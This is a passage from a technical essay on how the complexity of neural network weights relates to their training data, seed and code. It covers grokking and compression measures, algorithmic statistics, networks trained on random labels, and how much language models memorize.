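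| Qwen3-0.6B design, short run | 0.6 billion | 1 billion | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| GPT-2 small, retrained | 124 million | 9 billion (distinct) | 73 | 18 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70.6 billion | 15 trillion | 212 | 53 |
| OPEN-1B | 1.61 billion | 400 billion | 248 | 62 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 7 billion | 5.93 trillion | 847 | 212 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32.8 billion | 36 trillion | 1,100 | 270 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.2 billion | 36 trillion | 4,400 | 1,100 |

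If the trillions of tokens in the lower rows include repeated text, the true ratios are smaller. But Qwen3 8B's training text would have to repeat more than a thousand times for the recipe to be shorter than the weights.

### An image classifier

The comparison is much closer for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each of its 50,000 training images has 32 × 32 pixels with three one-byte colour values per pixel, so the images take up 153.6 megabytes. The labels add about 21 kilobytes. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has about 11 million weights in its CIFAR-10 version, or about 45 megabytes at 32 bits each. The raw images therefore take up more than three times as much space as the weights.

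Images compress well, however. *Integer Discrete Flows and Lossless Compression* (2019) compares standard image formats with a neural compressor called IDF. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports a better result with a newer neural compressor, W-PCDM. At the rates they report, the training images would take up:

| Compressor | Bits per colour value | Size of the 50,000 images |
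|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 153.6 MB |
| PNG | 5.89 | 113 MB |
| JPEG2000 | 5.20 | 100 MB |
| FLIF | 4.37 | 84 MB |
| IDF | 3.34 | 64 MB |
| W-PCDM | 2.37 | 45.5 MB |

The best result is almost exactly the size of the classifier's weights. But W-PCDM is itself a trained network, so the recipe would also have to include its weights, which the table leaves out. Listing the classifier's weights is therefore still shorter. Stored at 16 bits, they take up only about 22 megabytes, well below the best result.

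The recipe is shorter than the list if the classifier is large enough. The 84 megabytes of FLIF images take up as much space as 21 million 32-bit weights, and decompressing them requires no trained network. For a classifier with 40 million weights, or 160 megabytes, the recipe would be about half as long as the list. Training programs commonly crop and flip the images at random in each epoch, but the seed determines these changes, so the recipe contains each image only once.

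### What counts as data in a modern training run

The data term has to include everything that affects the weights and that the program can't compute. For a current language model, this includes data from later training stages as well as the pretraining text. Vergara-Browne and colleagues list another 150 billion tokens for Olmo 3's mid-training (a second stage on more selective text) and 45 billion for post-training (which turns a text predictor into an assistant). At 4 bits per token, these come to 600 billion and 180 billion bits, each more than the 112 billion bits in the 7B model's weights.

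**Fine-tuning examples.** The recipe for a fine-tuned network can be very short if it doesn't have to include the pretrained weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues designed programs that each consist of a Python script and compressed training examples. The program uses the network to decompress a batch of examples, trains on that batch, and then decompresses the next one with the updated network. The script takes only 2,832 bits, because they count libraries as part of the machine. Their largest dataset, 395,000 examples of school mathematics, compresses to about 30 million bits. The smallest network they tested, SmolLM3, has 3 billion weights, or 48 billion bits at 16 bits each, which is about 1,600 times the length of the recipe. Even storing the change in each weight as a single bit would take 3 billion bits, 100 times as many as the data.

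They find that SmolLM3's accuracy on these problems levels off only when programs reach about 50 billion bits, the length of a complete list of its weights. But those weights came from training on the mathematics examples, so if the training is reproducible, a program that replays it outputs the same weights and needs only about 30 million bits plus the code.

**Human ratings.** Developers often ask people which of two answers is better and train the model on their choices. Each choice contains at most one bit, so a million of them fit in 125 kilobytes. The questions also count as data, as do any answers the program can't regenerate.

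In reinforcement learning, a model acts in an environment and trains on the results. If the environment is a program, such as one that tests the model's code, the recipe includes that program and its list of problems, and the replay recomputes the environment's responses. But if the model browses live websites or talks to people, the recipe has to include their responses.

**Samples from the model itself.** Models often train on text that they wrote earlier in the same run. This text adds nothing to the recipe, because the replay reaches the same weights at the same point and generates the same text again. Sampling with a pseudorandom generator is deterministic, so it can't add Kolmogorov complexity, yet training on synthetic data can improve a model. Finzi and colleagues address this apparent paradox by arguing that computation creates information for an observer with limited computing power,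 which Kolmogorov complexity doesn't take into account. Choosing among the samples can lengthen the recipe. If a person picks the best of 16 samples, the recipe needs up to four more bits to record the choice, but it needs no extra bits if a program picks. All this assumes that the sampling software is as reproducible as the training code. If it isn't, the recipe must contain the samples or a record of the rounding decisions.

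**Outputs of other models.** According to *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Qwen3 8B learned in post-training from the outputs of a larger Qwen3 model, with either 32 billion or 235 billion weights. The recipe can include these outputs as text, or include the larger model and generate them again. The 32B model's weights take up 525 billion bits, as much as 131 billion tokens of its output at 4 bits per token. If there were fewer tokens than that, the recipe is shorter with the text than with the 32B model.

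An even shorter description may be possible if both models trained on the same 36 trillion tokens, as the published counts suggest, because the recipe for the smaller one would already contain the larger one's pretraining text. Describing the larger model would then require only its seed, its code and any further data from its own post-training. The replay would take much longer, but K doesn't include running time. For the same reason, a dataset that a short program can generate adds only the length of that program, however large the dataset is.

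### Why the bound can be far too high

The recipe contains the whole dataset, but the weights may retain very little of it. Suppose a model has a single weight, the fraction of heads in a million tosses of a fair coin. The recipe includes the full record of the tosses, which takes about a million bits. The weight depends only on the number of heads, which is between zero and a million and fits in 20 bits. Changing any one toss would change the weight, but the weight doesn't reveal how any particular toss came out.

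For a large network, we can put a limit on how much of the data it retains. The information that the weights W hold about the data D is K(D) − K(D|W), and this can't exceed the complexity of the weights, so

K(D) − K(D|W) ≤ K(W) ≤ Nb,

up to small terms. For Olmo 3 7B, Nb is 112 billion bits. If its text has a complexity close to 4 bits per token, the weights can hold at most 0.5% of the information in the text. The recipe includes the other 99.5% as well, because the program has to run the training on the actual text, and nobody knows how to get to the same weights without it.

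Much of that text is unpredictable even to a perfect model. Even with the exact probability of every next word in a news archive, it would still take bits to specify which names, dates and phrases occurred. Qiu and colleagues point out that the number of these bits grows at a constant rate with the amount of data, even after the model has stopped learning. Finzi and colleagues estimate that the structure a model can learn from a typical dataset is orders of magnitude smaller than this random part. Qiu and colleagues avoid encoding the random part by replacing the original dataset with other training samples, but their code describes a different network with similar abilities.

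Fine-tuning provides some evidence that a model can acquire an ability from much less data than developers usually give it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used a program of 1.2 million bits to get Olmo 3 32B to answer 78.4% of the school mathematics problems correctly, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. But the network that such a short program produces has different weights from one trained on the whole dataset, so the program's length doesn't bound the complexity of the network trained on the whole dataset.

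A long recipe is therefore no evidence that a network is complex. Suppose a network trains for one pass on 5 billion tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 65,536. The data take 80 billion bits, and almost certainly no compressor can shrink them noticeably. The best the network can learn is to give every token the same probability, and one line of code can do that.

We also can't use the length of the recipe to compare two networks. If the pretrained versions of Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B were trained on the same text, their recipes are almost equally long, at about 144 trillion bits each, although Qwen3 32B has four times as many weights.

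## Why a short description given the data does not show that a network is simple

Given its training text, OPEN-1B has a description of perhaps five million bits, about 5,000 times shorter than its weights. It is tempting to conclude that the network is simple, and that training favours simple networks. That would help to explain why trained networks do well on examples they have never seen, since a simple rule is unlikely to fit many examples by luck. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

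1. Training is deterministic, so the seed, data and code fix the weights.
2. The seed and the code are short.
3. So the weights have a short description given the data.
4. So the weights are simple.
5. So training favours simple networks.

The first three steps are the conditional recipe bound, and they hold for any exactly reproducible run. Step 4 drops the words "given the data". The complexity of the weights splits into two terms,

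K(W) = K(W|D) + [K(W) − K(W|D)],

and the bracket is the information that the data hold about the weights. The bound limits only the first term. For OPEN-1B, a K(W|D) of five million bits is compatible with a K(W) of five million bits or of 25 billion. Step 5 has a separate problem, which is that the bound depends on the length of the training code and on nothing else about it. Code that favours complicated networks can be just as short.

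### Lookup tables and pseudorandom answers

Suppose the task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. There are 12,769 pairs, and the training set contains 20% of them, or 2,554. If the training code copies the training set into the weights, the result is a lookup table. Given the data, a single copy instruction describes the whole table, so K(W|D) is close to zero. The table gets all 2,554 training pairs right but has no entry for the other 10,215.

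Using the conditional complexity where a formula needs the ordinary one can produce false guarantees. DeMoss and colleagues quote a bound due to Lotfi and colleagues, which holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ for a model h trained on n examples:

test error ≤ training error + √[(K(h) + 2 log K(h) + log(1/δ)) / 2n].

If K(W|D) replaced K(h), the bound would imply that the lookup table makes few errors on new pairs, where its answers are only guesses. The description measured by K(h) must not use the training examples. It therefore has to specify which 2,554 of the 12,769 pairs are in the table, which takes about 9,200 bits if the pairs were chosen at random. The square root is then greater than 1, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee about errors on new pairs.

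We can also build a trainer that does worse than copying. It fills in the 10,215 missing answers with pseudorandom numbers, then trains a large network until it fits the completed table. This adds only a few lines of code, so the conditional bound is barely higher than for ordinary training. But the network gets only about 1 in 113 new pairs right. Another trainer could search through all networks that fit the training pairs and keep the one whose weights a standard compressor shrinks least. The search would take impractically long, but the program for it is short.

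The bound therefore holds whether a trainer favors simple networks or disfavors them, so it can't be evidence of a bias either way. Real randomness would increase the bound, however. If coin tosses had supplied the missing answers, they would add about 70,000 bits to the conditional description.

A claim about simplicity bias has to put a price on the model itself. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, assume an ideal learner that picks the model p with the smallest value of

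L(p) + N × (excess bits per example),

where L(p) is the length of the model's description, N is the number of training examples, and the excess is how many more bits the model needs per label than the true probabilities would. If a complicated model costs 1,000 bits more than a simple one but saves 0.1 bits per example, this learner switches to it after 10,000 examples.

They tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits, where the network had to tell whether a digit was smaller or greater than five. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue. A watermark was more predictive, but using it required memorizing many patterns. As the training set grew, the networks changed which clues they relied on in the order that the formula predicts. This is evidence about what networks prefer, because they could have switched clues in a different order. Even here, L(p) isn't absolute. It depends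 on the learner and on any prior knowledge built into it, as Marty and colleagues note.

### Two checkpoints of one training run

An ordinary training run can produce first a memorizing network and later a generalizing one. On modular addition, a small transformer often fits all its training pairs within a few hundred steps while failing on nearly all the others. With some weight decay, the network may suddenly start to get the other pairs right after thousands or tens of thousands more steps. Power and colleagues first reported this delayed generalization in 2022 and named it grokking.

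Take a run that has memorized its training pairs by step 500 and generalizes by step 40,000. Both checkpoints come from the same seed, data and code. The only difference between their recipes is the number of steps t:

K(Wₜ|D) ≤ K(s) + K(T) + K(t) + O(1).

The number 500 fits in 9 bits and 40,000 in 16. The generalizing network is much the better model, but its recipe is just seven bits longer than that of the network that is correct only on its training pairs.

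Including the dataset in the description length doesn't help. The answers follow from a one-line rule, and if a pseudorandom generator picked the training pairs, another line and a seed reproduce the choice. K(D) is then tiny, so the unconditional recipe bound is also almost the same for both checkpoints. Any measure that separates them must be based on something other than the length of the shortest program that prints the exact weights.

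### What the lossy measure detects

DeMoss and colleagues' lossy compression does separate them. They trained one-layer transformers on addition and multiplication modulo 113, and two-layer ones on subtraction and division, with six random seeds per task. To measure a checkpoint's complexity, they first write each weight matrix as a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength (the singular value decomposition) and drop the weakest ones. Storing the ten strongest patterns of a 128 by 512 matrix takes 6,400 numbers instead of 65,536. Then they round all the numbers to multiples of a fixed step size. They search over cutoffs and step sizes for the version that bzip2 compresses to the smallest file, while keeping the training loss within 1 of the original's. The size of that file is their measure of complexity.

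The measured complexity rises as the network memorizes and falls as it generalizes. Without regularization such as weight decay, the networks never generalize and their complexity stays high. With plain bzip2, the measured complexity is almost flat throughout training. Rounding without dropping patterns gives files about twice as large, and it does not show the rise and fall for addition and subtraction in networks trained with weight decay alone. So the result depends on using a fairly good compressor.

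The compressed files are still too large to guarantee anything about test error. With 2,554 training examples, the square root in the bound above is below 1 only if K is less than about 5,100 bits. The transformer has roughly 230,000 weights, or 7 million bits at 32 bits each. If bzip2 alone barely shrinks them, compressing them 30 to 40 times better still leaves around 200,000 bits. DeMoss and colleagues say that none of their networks reaches a meaningful bound.

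In its ideal form, the measure defines a checkpoint's complexity as that of the simplest weights whose training loss is close enough to the checkpoint's own. The only property of the checkpoint that affects this value is its training loss, which is near zero both after memorization and after generalization. Because the generalizing network gets the same training pairs right as the memorizing one, it counts as a coarse version of that network, and the ideal value is nearly the same for both.

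The measured difference arises because the search covers only truncated and rounded copies of the given weights, and bzip2 can't rerun the training. DeMoss and colleagues measure how much detail a particular set of weights can lose before it stops fitting the training pairs.

### Later tests of the compression account

The idea that grokking is compression is older than this measure. *Grokking as Simplification*, by Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, proposed it using a count related to the number of linear pieces in the network's function. Later papers found a similar pattern with other measures. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) uses the block decomposition method, which cuts a string into small blocks and adds up estimates of their complexity. The resulting estimate drops sharply just as test accuracy jumps, in both a 2-layer and a 48-layer model. *Characterizing Learning in Deep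 Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) reports that a related estimate rises when a network begins to overfit.

Compression may not cause the generalization. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and tracked the effective rank of their weight matrices, which is roughly how many independent patterns a matrix uses. Every network memorized its training pairs within 250 steps, but those that generalized took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95% test accuracy. Their effective rank fell most steeply about 900 steps after they reached 95%, whether they got there early or late. In one key matrix, networks that generalized lost about 60% of their effective rank, compared with 15% to 23% for those that only memorized.

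Mehendale and Chopra also limited the rank of the matrices from the start of training, which should have made generalization happen earlier if low rank caused it. Limiting the matrix that feeds the network's middle layer didn't make generalization any earlier on average, and limiting the embedding (the matrix that turns each number into a vector) stopped 15 of 20 runs from generalizing at all. They conclude that compression is a signature of grokking rather than its cause. Effective rank is only one ingredient of the measure that DeMoss and colleagues use, so some other kind of simplification might still come before generalization, but I would want a similar experiment before accepting that.

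Another of their findings raises a doubt about tolerance-based measures in general. In a simpler network without attention, they could cut one matrix from 128 directions to 65 and keep the test accuracy, but keeping the outputs within 10% took at least 122. The network's scores for correct answers had risen so far above those for wrong ones that large errors in the outputs no longer changed which answer scored highest. A fixed tolerance on the loss might have the same weakness, since a more confident network can tolerate coarser rounding without being any simpler. The transformers do better on the stricter test of preserving outputs, where the number of directions needed per matrix fell from 27–53 before the transition to 8–13 after it.

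The timing of the measurement also matters. Truong (2026) found in *At-Grok Is Not Converged* that the effective rank of the embedding keeps falling for 10,000 steps or more after the network generalizes, so a value measured when it generalizes can be three to five times too high. Adding layer normalization, a standard rescaling step, reduced the share of the compression complete by that point from 87% to 25%. Truong exempts DeMoss and colleagues from this criticism because they track the whole training run.

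Some networks generalize without becoming easy to compress. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports that networks trained on several arithmetic tasks at once had nearly perfect accuracy with all 128 patterns in each weight matrix's change since initialization, but fell to chance when only the 64 strongest were kept. In *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025), networks trained on modular addition needed 32% of their weights to stay at 95% accuracy when their initial weights had one scale, but only 5% when the scale was smaller. The compressible regime disappeared with larger training batches and never appeared on a task based on the Ising model of magnets.

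The size of the weights cannot replace these measures. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* presents an optimizer that finds generalizing networks with large weights, although many accounts of grokking associate generalization with small weights.

### Optimal models in algorithmic statistics

The conditional bound does resemble a theorem about good models. Péter Gács, John Tromp and Paul Vitányi proved it in a general setting where a model of the data D is a finite set S that contains D. Describing D with the help of S takes K(S) bits for the set and log |S| bits to say which member is D. For 1,000 coin tosses with 900 heads, S could be the set of all sequences with exactly 900 heads. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi (2001), in *Algorithmic Statistics*, call S optimal if this two-part description is as short as any description of D can be, up to a constant:

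K(S) + log |S| = K(D) + O(1).

Any optimal model can be computed from D*, the shortest program for the data, with only O(1) extra bits. Ignoring constants, the proof takes three lines:

K(D) ≤ K(D,S) = K(S) + K(D|S*) ≤ K(S) + log |S|.

If S is optimal, the two ends are equal, so K(D,S) = K(D).

But K(D,S) = K(D) + K(S|D*) by the chain rule, so K(S|D*) = 0.

The first line holds because the shortest description of D and S together can't be shorter than the shortest description of D alone, and because D's position in a list of S's members is enough to pick it out of S. In the coin example, the short program that computes the model from the data just counts the heads.

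The theorem rules out models that contain information from outside the data. Gács and colleagues give the example of a set {D, y}, where y is an unrelated random string. D is a typical member of this set, and one bit picks it out. But describing the set also requires describing y, which nobody can compute from D, so the model isn't optimal. A network that retains 13 billion truly random bits from its initial weights isn't optimal for the same reason.

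Every optimal model therefore has a short description given the data, even a useless one. The set {D}, whose only member is the data, is optimal because K({D}) equals K(D) up to a constant and log 1 is zero. This set is the lookup table again, and Gács and colleagues call it a poor explanation.

Choosing the simplest optimal model excludes {D} in most cases, but the chosen model can be uninformative. Let k be the complexity of the data, and consider the set of all strings with complexity at most k. A program can list this set once it has the number k, and the set is an optimal model for every string of complexity k. If we accept such a list as a description of the set, no optimal model is simpler. Yet all we learn about the data from this model is their complexity. Gács and colleagues use the example of the opening digits of π, which share this model with many strings that have nothing to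 do with π. They conclude that the theory needs some restriction on which models to allow, and that restriction has to come from outside the theory.

### What the conditional bound does establish

The bound guarantees that nothing beyond the recipe entered the weights. Let y be any string at all, such as a password or the answers to an exam. One way to describe y given the data is to compute W first and then describe y with the help of W, so

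K(y|D) ≤ K(W|D) + K(y|W,D) + O(1).

Rearranging this and applying the conditional recipe bound gives

K(y|D) − K(y|W,D) ≤ K(s) + K(T) + O(1).

For somebody who already has the data, the weights can shorten the description of a string y, such as the answers to an exam, by at most the length of the seed and the code. If the answers have nothing to do with the data, the seed or the code, the weights contain no information about them. If training uses true randomness instead of a seed, the weights can contain more information about y by chance, but Gács and colleagues prove that the probability of gaining d bits this way is at most about 2⁻ᵈ. For example, a training run with random starting weights has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of gaining 20 bits of information about a password.

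A short description given the data establishes where the information in the weights came from, which is why replaying a training run can expose undeclared training data. But it does not distinguish information about individual training examples from information about the rule behind them, since both come from the data.

### The training code as an explanation of the network

Perhaps the recipe is still the best explanation of a network that we have. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, while the trained network has millions of weights that nobody can make sense of. They hold that, at least so far, people have found only compact descriptions meaningful. The code is compact, and an engineer who understands it can change it to build a network for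 a different task. They recommend that neuroscientists likewise study how brains develop and learn, and worry less about how an adult brain's connections produce its behaviour.

Even if a trained network has a short description given its random seed, training data and training code, its weights are unlikely to be compact themselves. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones. No short principle implies these facts, so a network has to store them to reproduce them. By contrast, three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without ever losing, although there are 255,168 possible games. Go is probably more like the balloon example, since nobody has found a compact way to judge a position.

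Go, like tic-tac-toe, has low Kolmogorov complexity. A short program could play it perfectly by searching every continuation to the end, but would take far too long to run. Lillicrap and Kording must mean descriptions that people or computers can use in a reasonable time, and for these their claim about Go is plausible.

The code is also compact only because it leaves out the data. Lillicrap and Kording accept this, and say that nobody can communicate a large dataset to another person in a way that conveys all of it. But then the 100 lines describe how to get from a dataset to a network, and would produce a different network from a different dataset. Their short description is K(T), which specifies the weights only when the data is also given.

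A more serious objection is that a reader can't learn from the recipe what the network computes. Lillicrap and Kording concede that we can't say how a trained network distinguishes a cat from a dog. In the case of the grokking checkpoints, someone could understand every line of the training code, know the seed and have all the training pairs, and still be unable to say whether the network at step 40,000 can add. To find out, they would have to run the training and test the result.

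Nanda and colleagues examined this small network's weights and showed in 2023 that it adds by representing numbers as waves, as Mehendale and Chopra recount. In effect, each number becomes an angle on a circle, and the network combines sines and cosines of the two angles to get the cosine of their sum. Angles wrap around after a full turn, as remainders wrap around after 113, so the network gets the right answer without any division. The training code contains nothing about circles or waves. Zhong and colleagues, whom Mehendale and Chopra also cite, found that networks trained on modular arithmetic can learn different algorithms, so even an expert who knows the task can't tell which method a network uses just by reading its training recipe.

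Lillicrap and Kording could fairly answer that addition is an easy case. They expect compact descriptions to exist where the world is simple, and computing a remainder is simple. They also allow that people may one day understand a network trained on photographs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) is more hopeful, because researchers can inspect, copy and alter a language model in ways they can't with a brain, but it too describes a field with many intriguing results and little agreement on a framework. The training code is still the better guide to building another large language model, though it is little help in predicting what the existing one will do with a new input.

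## Telling memorized content from learned structure

Given its training set, a lookup table has as short a description as a network that can add, because the training set already contains the labels. If a program gets only the inputs, such as a set of photographs, it has to contain the labels itself. If it gets the process or distribution that the examples came from, the only data it has to contain is what is specific to this sample. How much a network counts as having memorized therefore depends on what the program is given.

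### Paying for the labels

Write X for the training inputs and Y for their labels, so that D is X and Y together. Given X, a program can output the weights by first producing the labels and then replaying the training run:

K(W|X) ≤ K(Y|X) + K(s) + K(T) + O(1).

If the network gets every training label right, there is a lower bound too. Let E be the evaluation program, which runs the network on the inputs and prints its answers. Anyone who has X can get the labels from the weights and E, so

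K(Y|X) ≤ K(W|X) + K(E) + O(1).

Together, up to O(1),

K(Y|X) − K(E) ≤ K(W|X) ≤ K(Y|X) + K(s) + K(T).

So given the inputs, the weights are as complex as the labels, give or take the length of some code.

Labels chosen at random from the ten classes for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images take 50,000 × log₂ 10 bits, or about 21 kilobytes, and almost certainly no program can shorten them noticeably. The weights of a ResNet-18 take up about 2,000 times as much space. The true labels are much easier to predict from the images, so *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) can encode them in 45,300 bits, compared with about 166,000 for the random labels.

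The length of the code is a nuisance here, because a training program can easily be longer than 166,000 bits. We can remove it by giving the program T for free as well. T has to run the network in order to train it, so it already contains E, and up to O(1)

K(Y|X,T) ≤ K(W|X,T) ≤ K(Y|X,T) + K(s).

The seed adds a negligible number of bits, so weights that reproduce the random labels have a complexity of almost exactly 166,000 bits given the images and the code.

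A few mistakes change this only slightly. If the network gets 1% of the random labels wrong, listing the 500 mistakes and their corrections takes about 5,600 bits, so the weights must still account for the other 160,000 bits or so.

### Networks trained on random labels

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues trained standard convolutional networks on images with random labels, and the networks reached 100% accuracy on those training images, as Blier and Ollivier recount. Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020) report in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights* that weight decay, dropout (switching off random neurons during training) and random changes to the images only slow this memorization. The same kind of network does well on new images when trained on true labels, so the number of weights alone can't explain why it generalizes.

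Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, later estimated how much information random labels add to the weights. They trained a small classifier on 30,000 CIFAR-10 images, replacing a varying share of the labels with random ones. They added noise to the weights during training to limit how much information the weights could hold, and calculated an upper bound on that amount. Fully random labels raised the bound by about 4.3 bits per image. A random choice among ten classes contains 3.3 bits, so the increase is roughly the expected size, and the excess may well be because the calculation gives an upper bound.

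Achille and Soatto also predicted when a network would memorize. They added a penalty to the loss, equal to β times the information in the weights. Memorizing one more random label lowers the loss by log₂ 10 bits and raises the penalty by β log₂ 10, so it reduces the total only if β is less than 1. They tried three architectures on 10,000 random labels. Each switched abruptly from fitting all the labels to fitting hardly any as β rose past a value near 1. With true labels, the network still fitted the data over a wide range of β above 1. A fact about what cats look like helps with thousands of labels, so storing it can lower the loss by more than it raises the penalty, even when β is above 1.

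An experiment by Blier and Ollivier fits this account. They trained networks on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, with a method that fully penalizes information in the weights (in effect, β = 1). With true labels, information in the weights made up about half of the total description length. With random labels, the networks learned nothing and the weights contained no information. Blier and Ollivier correctly conclude that deep networks do not compress random labels, but only the networks trained with the penalty had weights free of information about those labels. Ordinary training, which had no such penalty, fitted the random labels, so the resulting weights must contain nearly all of the labels' 199,000 bits.

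### Two networks that fit the same labels

The two-sided bound separates datasets well but barely separates two networks that fit the same data. Suppose one network gets the true CIFAR-10 labels right by storing each one separately, while another has learned what cats and ships look like. If the same code produced both from different seeds, their complexities given the images and the code differ by little more than the length of a seed. Storing the labels separately doesn't make a network more complex by this measure, because K is the length of the shortest description of the labels, which can be a program that recognizes cats and ships. For the same reason, the bound doesn't separate the memorizing grokking checkpoint from the generalizing one.

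In Shannon's terms, the bound becomes an equality. Fix the inputs, the seed and the code, and let only the labels vary. If training always fits the labels, the labels determine the weights and the weights determine the labels, so

H(W|X) = H(Y|X).

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use H(W|X) as the average description length of the weights when training is deterministic. When training involves real randomness, they subtract the entropy it contributes, which leaves I(Y;W|X).

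They also keep the data source fixed. If the source gives every image exactly one possible label, then H(Y|X) is zero, and the weights have no entropy once the inputs are known, no matter how complicated the labelling rule is. Entropy measures only what could have turned out differently, so it leaves out the information needed to describe a fixed source.

### Giving away the data source

To measure what the weights hold about the source, we have to let the source vary too. Suppose chance picks a source, the source produces the dataset D, and training turns D into W. We can expand the information that W holds about the dataset and the source together in two ways:

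I(W; D, source) = I(W;source) + I(W;D|source)

I(W; D, source) = I(W;D) + I(W;source|D).

If the weights depend on the source only through the data, then somebody who already has the data can't learn anything more about the source from the weights. So I(W;source|D) is zero, and

I(W;D) = I(W;source) + I(W;D|source).

I(W;source) measures the learned structure and I(W;D|source) measures the memorized content. When training is deterministic, H(W|D) is zero, so I(W;D) equals H(W) and the two terms add up to the entropy of the weights.

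The condition fails if information about the source reaches the weights other than through D. For example, a fine-tuned network may start from weights trained on another dataset from the same source, or an engineer may use a validation set to choose the seed. Counting the extra data as part of D restores the equality.

Here is a toy example. A coin toss decides the task, say whether "1" means yes or no. The dataset states this one bit and then lists 100 further coin tosses that have nothing to do with it. Three learners keep different parts of the dataset as their weights:

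| What the learner keeps | Learned structure (bits) | Memorized content (bits) | Entropy of the weights given the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task bit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Only the 100 tosses | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The last column, the Shannon counterpart of K(W|D), is zero for all three learners. Only the split by source shows that the first learner has exactly the information it needs for the task.

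Achille and Soatto point out that the learned structure can't exceed the entropy of the source, which stays constant as the dataset grows, whereas a network that overfits has to store more information with every example. In the toy example, a thousand more coin tosses would add a thousand bits of memorized content to the second learner but no information about the task.

### How memorized labels lower the training loss

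Achille and Soatto use the same idea to break up the training loss of a classifier. Measured in bits and averaged over datasets, the loss over the training set is

H(Y|X,source) + I(source;Y|X,W) + inefficiency − I(Y;W|X,source).

The first term is how unpredictable the labels are even to someone who knows the source. The second is information about the source that is in the labels but not in the weights. The inefficiency is the extra loss from the network predicting worse than its weights would allow. The last term, the memorized information about the labels, is subtracted, so training can reduce the loss by memorizing.

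For example, the first term is 3,322 bits for 1,000 images with random labels from ten classes. Only the last term can cancel it, so a network with a loss of zero must have memorized all 3,322 bits in its weights.

Harutyunyan and colleagues treat the source as fixed, so that I(W;Y|X) consists entirely of memorized labels. They prove that a network with little of this information must get many training labels wrong. If r is the expected share of errors among n examples with k classes, then

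H(r) + r log₂(k − 1) ≥ [H(Y|X) − I(W;Y|X)] / n,

where H(r) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability r. They apply this to a version of MNIST in which 80% of the labels are wrong. The noise amounts to 3.26 bits per label. A network that has memorized none of it makes at least 80% errors on the training set. With one bit memorized per example, the minimum falls to 40.5%, and a network without any errors must have memorized all 3.26 bits.

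On this dataset, a training accuracy above 20% is a sign of memorization. Ordinary networks soon exceeded 20%, even with dropout or weight decay, and did poorly on clean images. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a second network to predict the weight updates without access to the labels, and used its predictions to keep label information out of the classifier. The classifier's accuracy on the noisy training labels stayed at 20%, and it did well on the clean images.

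A network can memorize inputs as well as labels. Harutyunyan and colleagues split the information that the weights hold about the training data as I(W;D) = I(W;X) + I(W;Y|X), where X is the inputs and Y the labels. A network that stored every training photograph but no label noise would have a large first term and a second term of zero. For language models, separating inputs from labels hardly helps, because the same text serves as both.

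### Bits memorized by language models

A common test for memorization in language models is to give the model the start of a training passage and check whether it continues the passage word for word. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models do this more often the larger they are, the more often the passage appears in the training data, and the longer the prompt is. But a correct continuation doesn't prove that the model has stored the text. A model that can do arithmetic will answer "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" correctly whether or not it has seen the answer.

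Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, correct for this with a reference model that stands for the data source. They define the memorized part of a text x, which they call unintended memorization, as

K(x | reference) − K(x | reference, trained model).

Memorization can be measured as the number of bits the trained model saves someone who already has the reference model. In practice, the estimate uses the code lengths implied by the two models' probabilities, taking the shorter code for each text. For example, if the reference model needs 40 bits for a sentence containing a phone number and the trained model needs 10, the trained model has memorized 30 bits. If the reference model can calculate 2¹⁰⁰ itself, the trained model saves no bits on the answer, so the answer doesn't count as memorized.

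To find out how much a model can memorize, Morris and colleagues trained transformers on random text. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits. Because the text's distribution is known exactly and has no structure to learn, every bit a model saves in encoding the text is memorized. They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million weights, each on datasets of many sizes. The memorized amount grew with the dataset until it reached a ceiling proportional to the number of weights. This ceiling averaged 3.5 bits per weight for 16-bit training and 3.8 for 32-bit training, so doubling the precision raised capacity by less than a tenth. A model with 6.9 million weights could hold about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 of the random sequences.

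If this rate holds for much larger models, Olmo 3 7B can memorize at most about 25 billion bits, or 0.1% of the information in its pretraining text. The model's storage size alone gave a limit of 0.5%.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on real web text, after removing duplicates. The models memorized small datasets almost entirely. Once a dataset contained more bits than the model could hold, the model began to do better on new text. They suggest that a model without room for each passage has to store what many passages share. The amount memorized, measured against a larger reference model, first rose with dataset size and then fell. When prompted with 32 tokens, models trained on the smallest datasets could complete every training sequence. Models trained on the largest datasets completed training sequences about as often as unseen ones, so nearly all of these successes came from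 generalization.

They also fitted a formula to small models that predicts how well an attacker can tell whether a passage was in the training data from the model's loss on it. They tested the formula on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, using three dataset sizes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, it predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, and the actual scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. Current models train on more than 100 tokens per weight, and for these the formula predicts scores no better than guessing on an average passage. An attacker may still do better than guessing on passages that occur many times in the data.

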